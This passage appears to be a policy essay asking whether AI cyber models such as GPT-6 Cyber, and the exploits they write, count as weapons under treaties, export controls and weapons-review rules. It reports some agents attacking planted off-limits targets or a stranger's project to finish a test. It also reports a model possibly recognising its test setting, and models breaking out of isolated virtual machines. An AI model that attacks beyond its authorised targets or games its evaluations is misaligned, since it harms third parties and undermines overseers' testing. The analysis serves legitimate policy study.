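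The larger result concerns the Linux kernel, which runs on Android phones and many cloud servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that an automated system validated 948 flaws in one run and wrote a patch for each. Each flaw lets an ordinary user gain "root", or full control of the machine. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of agents chose the 7% of the code most worth checking, and another found 2,308 possible bugs in it within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these and wrote exploits for the most promising, using machines with the usual protections switched on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws with the same system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

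CNA adds that only 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The other 360 are weaker evidence of discovery, although attackers can still use a known flaw until people install the fix. When the scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, 61 of the flaws had patches in the main version of Linux, 43 had patches waiting, and developers were discussing 299 more in public. These 403 flaws are 43% of the total. The figures don't support a report, relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, that the owners of the affected software had patched everything. OpenAI therefore probably held hundreds of exploits that still worked on up-to-date machines when it announced them.

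### Four ways to define a weapon

A thing can count as a weapon because of its owner's purpose, its design, its technical features, or the harm people cause with it. Existing laws and studies weigh these factors differently.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines weapons by their purpose. It bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not a tonne. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 takes the same approach. Chlorine is used to purify drinking water, but it was also used to kill soldiers in the First World War. Under the convention, it is a weapon only if its owner intends a prohibited use or holds a type or quantity that doesn't fit a permitted use. This definition also covers poisons invented after the treaty was written,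 including any that come from a biological design tool.

Inspectors can't observe purpose directly, so the conventions use type and quantity as evidence of it. For software, quantity is not useful evidence, because anyone can make a million copies of an exploit for free.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) requires member states to make it a crime to produce, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access to a computer. The person must act intentionally, without right, and with the intent that someone use the program for an offence. The article excludes authorised testing and protection of computer systems. According to the convention's explanatory report, the drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise. They feared that if the article covered only programs designed exclusively for crime, the offence would be too hard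 to prove, but they also didn't want to cover every program a criminal might use.

The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 they added controls related to "intrusion software". To qualify, software must avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and it must also take data, change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The controls cover systems "specially designed or modified" to generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

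Security researchers objected that sending details of a flaw to a software maker abroad might require a licence. In 2017 the members exempted technology that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The American version, in force since 2022, also lets companies export most of these items without a licence. A company loses that exception if it has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's authorisation, so a control first based on technical features now depends heavily on the user and the purpose.

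Thomas Rid and Peter McBurney's 2012 article *Cyber-Weapons* defines a cyber weapon as code used, or designed to be used, with the aim of threatening or causing physical, functional or mental harm to structures, systems or living beings. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by international lawyers, uses a narrower definition, which covers cyber means of warfare that are used, designed or intended to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. An attack that shut down a bank's payment system for an hour would cause functional harm, so Rid and McBurney's definition could cover it, but the manual's experts disagreed about when a loss of function counts as damage. Neither definition covers a program that only copies secrets.

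### The four definitions applied

The table applies these definitions to four pieces of software. The biological and chemical conventions don't cover software, so their column shows what would follow if lawmakers copied their approach.

| Software | Purpose (biological and chemical conventions) | Primary design (Budapest) | Technical features (Wassenaar) | Use to cause harm (Rid and McBurney, Tallinn) |
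|---|---|---|---|---|
| A penetration-testing program, which security staff use to attack systems with the owner's consent | No, if its owner keeps it for such tests | No | Often controlled, unless it is freely published | Only if someone uses it, or means to, for harm |
| A working exploit | No, if its owner keeps it to prove a flaw to the maintainers | Depends on why the author wrote it | Not controlled itself | Only if someone uses it, or means to, for harm |
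| A general model that refuses attack requests | No | No | Probably not controlled | No, unless someone gets past the refusals to do harm |
| The same model with refusals removed for vetted users | No, while they do authorised work | Probably not | Unclear | Depends on the user |

The sharpest disagreement is over the testing program and the exploit. Under Wassenaar, a company may need a licence to export the program that delivers an exploit, but not to export the exploit itself, which is the part that breaks into the computer. The controls leave out intrusion software itself because a traveller with an infected laptop would otherwise arguably be exporting controlled software.

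The definitions also conflict when software changes hands. If a thief steals one of OpenAI's Linux exploits, the code stays the same but its purpose changes from repair to crime. It would then be a weapon under the purpose definition, but its status under Wassenaar's technical description would not change. Under the Budapest Convention, a court would have to decide whether code that OpenAI wrote to prove a flaw was "designed or adapted primarily" for an offence. It probably wasn't, though the thief would still be guilty of any break-in.

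The fourth row is unclear because there is more than one way to remove refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme. In August, the Blue tier offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, filters outside the model. Switching off a filter does not modify the model to generate anything, so Wassenaar's wording fits this case poorly. The Red tier offered a separate model for exploit work, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

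GPT-6 Cyber, the successor to that model, fits the wording much better. OpenAI gave it extra training in this work, and its exploits defeat a machine's protections and take control of the machine. OpenAI could argue that it designed the model to find and repair flaws, and that writing an exploit is part of proving that a flaw is real. Customers also use the model over the internet while the software stays on OpenAI's computers, and American officials have generally not treated such remote use as an export. Judged by its design, purpose and intended use, GPT-6 Cyber is not a weapon when a tester uses it with the system owner's consent.

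### Reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol doesn't define a weapon, but this matters less because the requirement also covers the broader category of "means or method".

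An army would need a weapons review for an exploit meant to disable an enemy's radar, but not for a penetration-testing program used on its own network. It would not need one for a general model that refuses attack requests and is used to plan food deliveries, but it probably would for a version without refusals acquired for attacks. If the army bought that version for defence and later told it to attack, no new purchase would prompt a review. The word "adopts" arguably covers this change of use, but someone would have to notice the change for a review to take place.

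The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policies. A 2011 US Air Force instruction required legal reviews of cyber capabilities as well as weapons, but excluded software intended solely to give access to an opponent's computers for collecting data. This exclusion works badly for an agent, which may use the same access to copy files and later to delete them.

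The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most such systems before development and again before use. However, the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would cover an armed drone controlled by an AI agent but not the same agent choosing and attacking a power station's computers. None of the four items in the table would count as an autonomous weapon system under the directive.

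Reviewers of an attacking agent would need evidence that it attacks only its assigned targets. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber with planted off-limits targets, much as it had tested Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that, without special safety instructions, the model attacked them in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. At those rates, the older model would commit about 55 violations in 1,000 runs, and the new model would have about a 50% chance of committing at least one (1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 50%). With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations.

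The improvement may not carry over to other situations. According to The Vanguard USA, the model's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI based this test on the same incident. The model may have learned to recognise the setting. A military reviewer would need a test that the developer had not used in training, with targets that look like the hospitals and power stations near a real target.

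### The exploit, the model or the user

An exploit most resembles a traditional weapon, because it is finished and aimed at a target. It often stops working when the target's owner installs a patch, but a model can then write a new exploit. The Linux run cost $1,213,430 in computing, or about $1,280 for each flaw it exploited. An attacker might not get a single exploit for $1,280, because much of the total was spent on searching the code. The total also excludes the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its results.

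Even so, the Linux exploits weaken part of a prediction by Rid and McBurney, who expected the most destructive cyber weapons to need a great deal of money, time and intelligence about the particular target. The exploits are general-purpose, so they weaken only the part about money and time. There is also a little evidence about target intelligence from Dragos, a partner of OpenAI and the firm that analysed the Monterrey attack. Dragos put a model on a mock power-plant network and told it almost nothing. The model separated the industrial equipment from the office computers and found two unknown flaws in software for protective relays, the devices that trip circuit breakers. The flaws exposed the relays' settings, which falls well short of causing a blackout.

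A model is therefore closer to a factory than to a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines production facilities separately from weapons, based on whether anyone designed, built or used them to make chemical weapons. States can inspect or close such a plant even though it is not itself a weapon. Lawmakers could likewise control a model that writes exploits without calling it a weapon.

The comparison with a factory is less useful when the model works as an agent. A factory ships its product to somebody else, who decides where to use it. An agent can choose a target computer, write the exploit and run it within an hour, so no finished weapon exists before the attack begins. An official could examine in advance only the model together with its tools, permissions, user and goal.

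What a model is permitted to do made a large difference in RemoteExploitBench, a test of remote attacks. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, according to ETV Bharat, while Astra refused them all, even with the wider permissions of Daybreak Blue. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test apparently had about 20. Astra's refusals don't show whether it could have completed the tasks. OpenAI rates both models Critical, but a customer who wants an exploit can get one from GPT-6 Cyber and, at least in this test, not from Astra.

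When judging a past act, it is best to define the weapon as the combination of a model or exploit, access to a target, and someone directing it who means to do harm. If nobody means harm, as when an agent attacks a stranger's project to finish a test, definitions based on purpose don't fit, although the damage may be the same. The combination is a poor basis for rules meant to prevent harm, because officials would usually learn about the user's intentions too late. They have to control something they can find beforehand, which in practice means the model and access to it.

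### Who may use the model

Developers now control access by sorting customers into tiers. Daybreak Red is for work such as penetration testing and exploit development. Customers must apply to use it, and by default their API requests must come from approved networks. Google also gave vetted defenders priority when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September, and Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program around three tiers a week later, Riley reports.

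OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbids even vetted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or carrying out destructive or unauthorised tests. The ban on malware is hard to apply from the code alone, because a working exploit may be part of either malware or a legitimate test. OpenAI therefore monitors for actions outside the user's authorisation, which requires knowing what the target's owner agreed to. A dishonest tester could presumably forge that consent.

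OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) justifies the tiers by the need to equip defenders before attackers have similar tools. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers reply that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. They have a point, since nobody vets the attackers. But by the latest estimates, open models were still months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, so removing the limits would also give attackers capabilities they don't yet have. Speeding up the approval process would be a safer way to help defenders than dropping the checks.

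### Whether a threshold marks a weapon

A simpler rule would be to call a model a weapon once it crosses a capability threshold such as Critical. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A weapon gives its holder the power to do severe harm at will.
2. An ordinary hacking tool doesn't give that power to most people, because the user has to supply the skill.
3. A Critical model supplies the skill and needs little more than a goal.
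4. A model therefore becomes a weapon when it reaches Critical.

The Zero Energy test supports the third step well. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the successful agents needed no human help. The rule would also be practical, because testers can measure ability before anyone is hurt, while a purpose may stay hidden until an attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent. It defines weapons by purpose, but it also puts very strict limits on a list of especially dangerous chemicals. A country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total, whatever the purpose.

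The first step is the weak one, because many things that aren't weapons give their holders this power. A quarry's explosives, for example, could destroy a building. Supporters of the rule can cite the fact that governments license explosives without waiting for evidence of a crime, but the licence controls a dangerous material without classifying the quarry as an arsenal. The chemical list doesn't support the argument either, because its chemicals, such as sarin, have little or no peaceful use, whereas a model like Astra routinely writes ordinary software.

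A further objection is that defenders use the same ability. OpenAI's Firefox work produced tests and proposed patches for the browser's makers, and one patch can protect millions of people. OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber with other models to break out of isolated virtual machines, then patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. If a model is a weapon because it can find such flaws, the people who most need to find them would be using a weapon to secure their own systems.

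But attackers may benefit more than defenders from the same ability, because a defender has to fix nearly every flaw and an attacker may need only one. Suppose defenders have fixed 95% of the flaws in a program, and an attacker working from the old code finds ten at random. The chance that at least one is still unfixed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That chance is lower if both sides use the same model and tend to find the same flaws, and higher if users are slow to install patches. A model's score therefore doesn't show which side will benefit more, because that depends on who gets the model first and how quickly repairs spread.

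The hardest problem for the rule is access. OpenAI put Astra on general release in September with a Critical rating, so under this rule it sold a weapon to the public. Supporters could accept that conclusion and argue that a gun in a locked cabinet is still a gun, and that an attacker could get past a model's refusals or steal its weights. This is their best reply, but a gun counts as a weapon because its maker designed it to shoot. A general model with a blocked ability is more like a tank of chlorine at a waterworks, which needs a good lock although it isn't a chemical weapon.

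The rule also misses software that most people would call a weapon. A program written to wipe a hospital's computers meets Rid and McBurney's definition, but writing it may take far less ability than Critical requires. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, which is below Critical. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that together let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. A vetted user who turned dishonest would have found it more useful than a Critical model that refused to help.

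Finally, OpenAI wrote the threshold, applies it and can change it. That may be tolerable for a company's safety policy, but a law that punishes people for supplying weapons needs a definition that the supplier can't change. Even the current rating is debatable. Riley reports that neither GPT-6 Cyber nor Astra got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges.

The claim is therefore mistaken, although the reasons for it are good reasons to control access more strictly. A developer can use a threshold to judge when theft or misuse of a model would be disastrous. Whether someone has turned the model into a weapon depends on what they intend to do with it and whether they can reach a target.

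### Export controls on models

Governments can restrict the export of a model without deciding that it is a weapon, because export-control lists also include dual-use goods. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best of those public models, so this exemption would have covered more capable closed models as open models improved.

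The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements.

Thirteen months later, the same department sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models, Mythos and Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter, dated 12 June 2026, required the company to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of them. The law firm calls the extension of export controls to models and to the provision of access to them unprecedented. Ordinary export rules leave a gap for remote use. An order that covers access closes that gap because it applies even if the weights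 never leave the company's computers.

The letter's stated reason concerned users rather than technical features. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, relays a Reuters report that the department feared use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. But SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It therefore applied even to a Canadian nurse who used Fable 5 to plan shifts. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, and it disabled access to both models.

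The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so outsiders could not check how well its reasons supported its scope. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one. A letter is quick, which is useful if a dangerous model is already on sale, but it gives other developers little idea of which abilities would bring them the same treatment.

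The controls lasted 18 days. In a letter dated 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either family of models, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Before the letter, the government had authorised release to specific trusted partners, much as companies do with their own access tiers.

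At the end of 2026, no state appears to control the weights of general AI models as arms or to have a standing dual-use control that names them. The United States, Britain and the European Union still apply the Wassenaar controls to systems that generate or deliver intrusion software, and these might cover GPT-6 Cyber if OpenAI sent its weights abroad. China has restricted exports of some AI technology since 2020, including personalised recommendation algorithms, but it did not design those restrictions for models that find software flaws. The United States also still has general restrictions on sanctioned buyers and military users.

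OpenAI's own approval process is therefore the main check on which foreign customers get GPT-6 Cyber. Like a licensing office, it considers who the customer is and what the work is for. However, OpenAI earns money from the customers it approves, and a customer it turns down has no obvious right of appeal.
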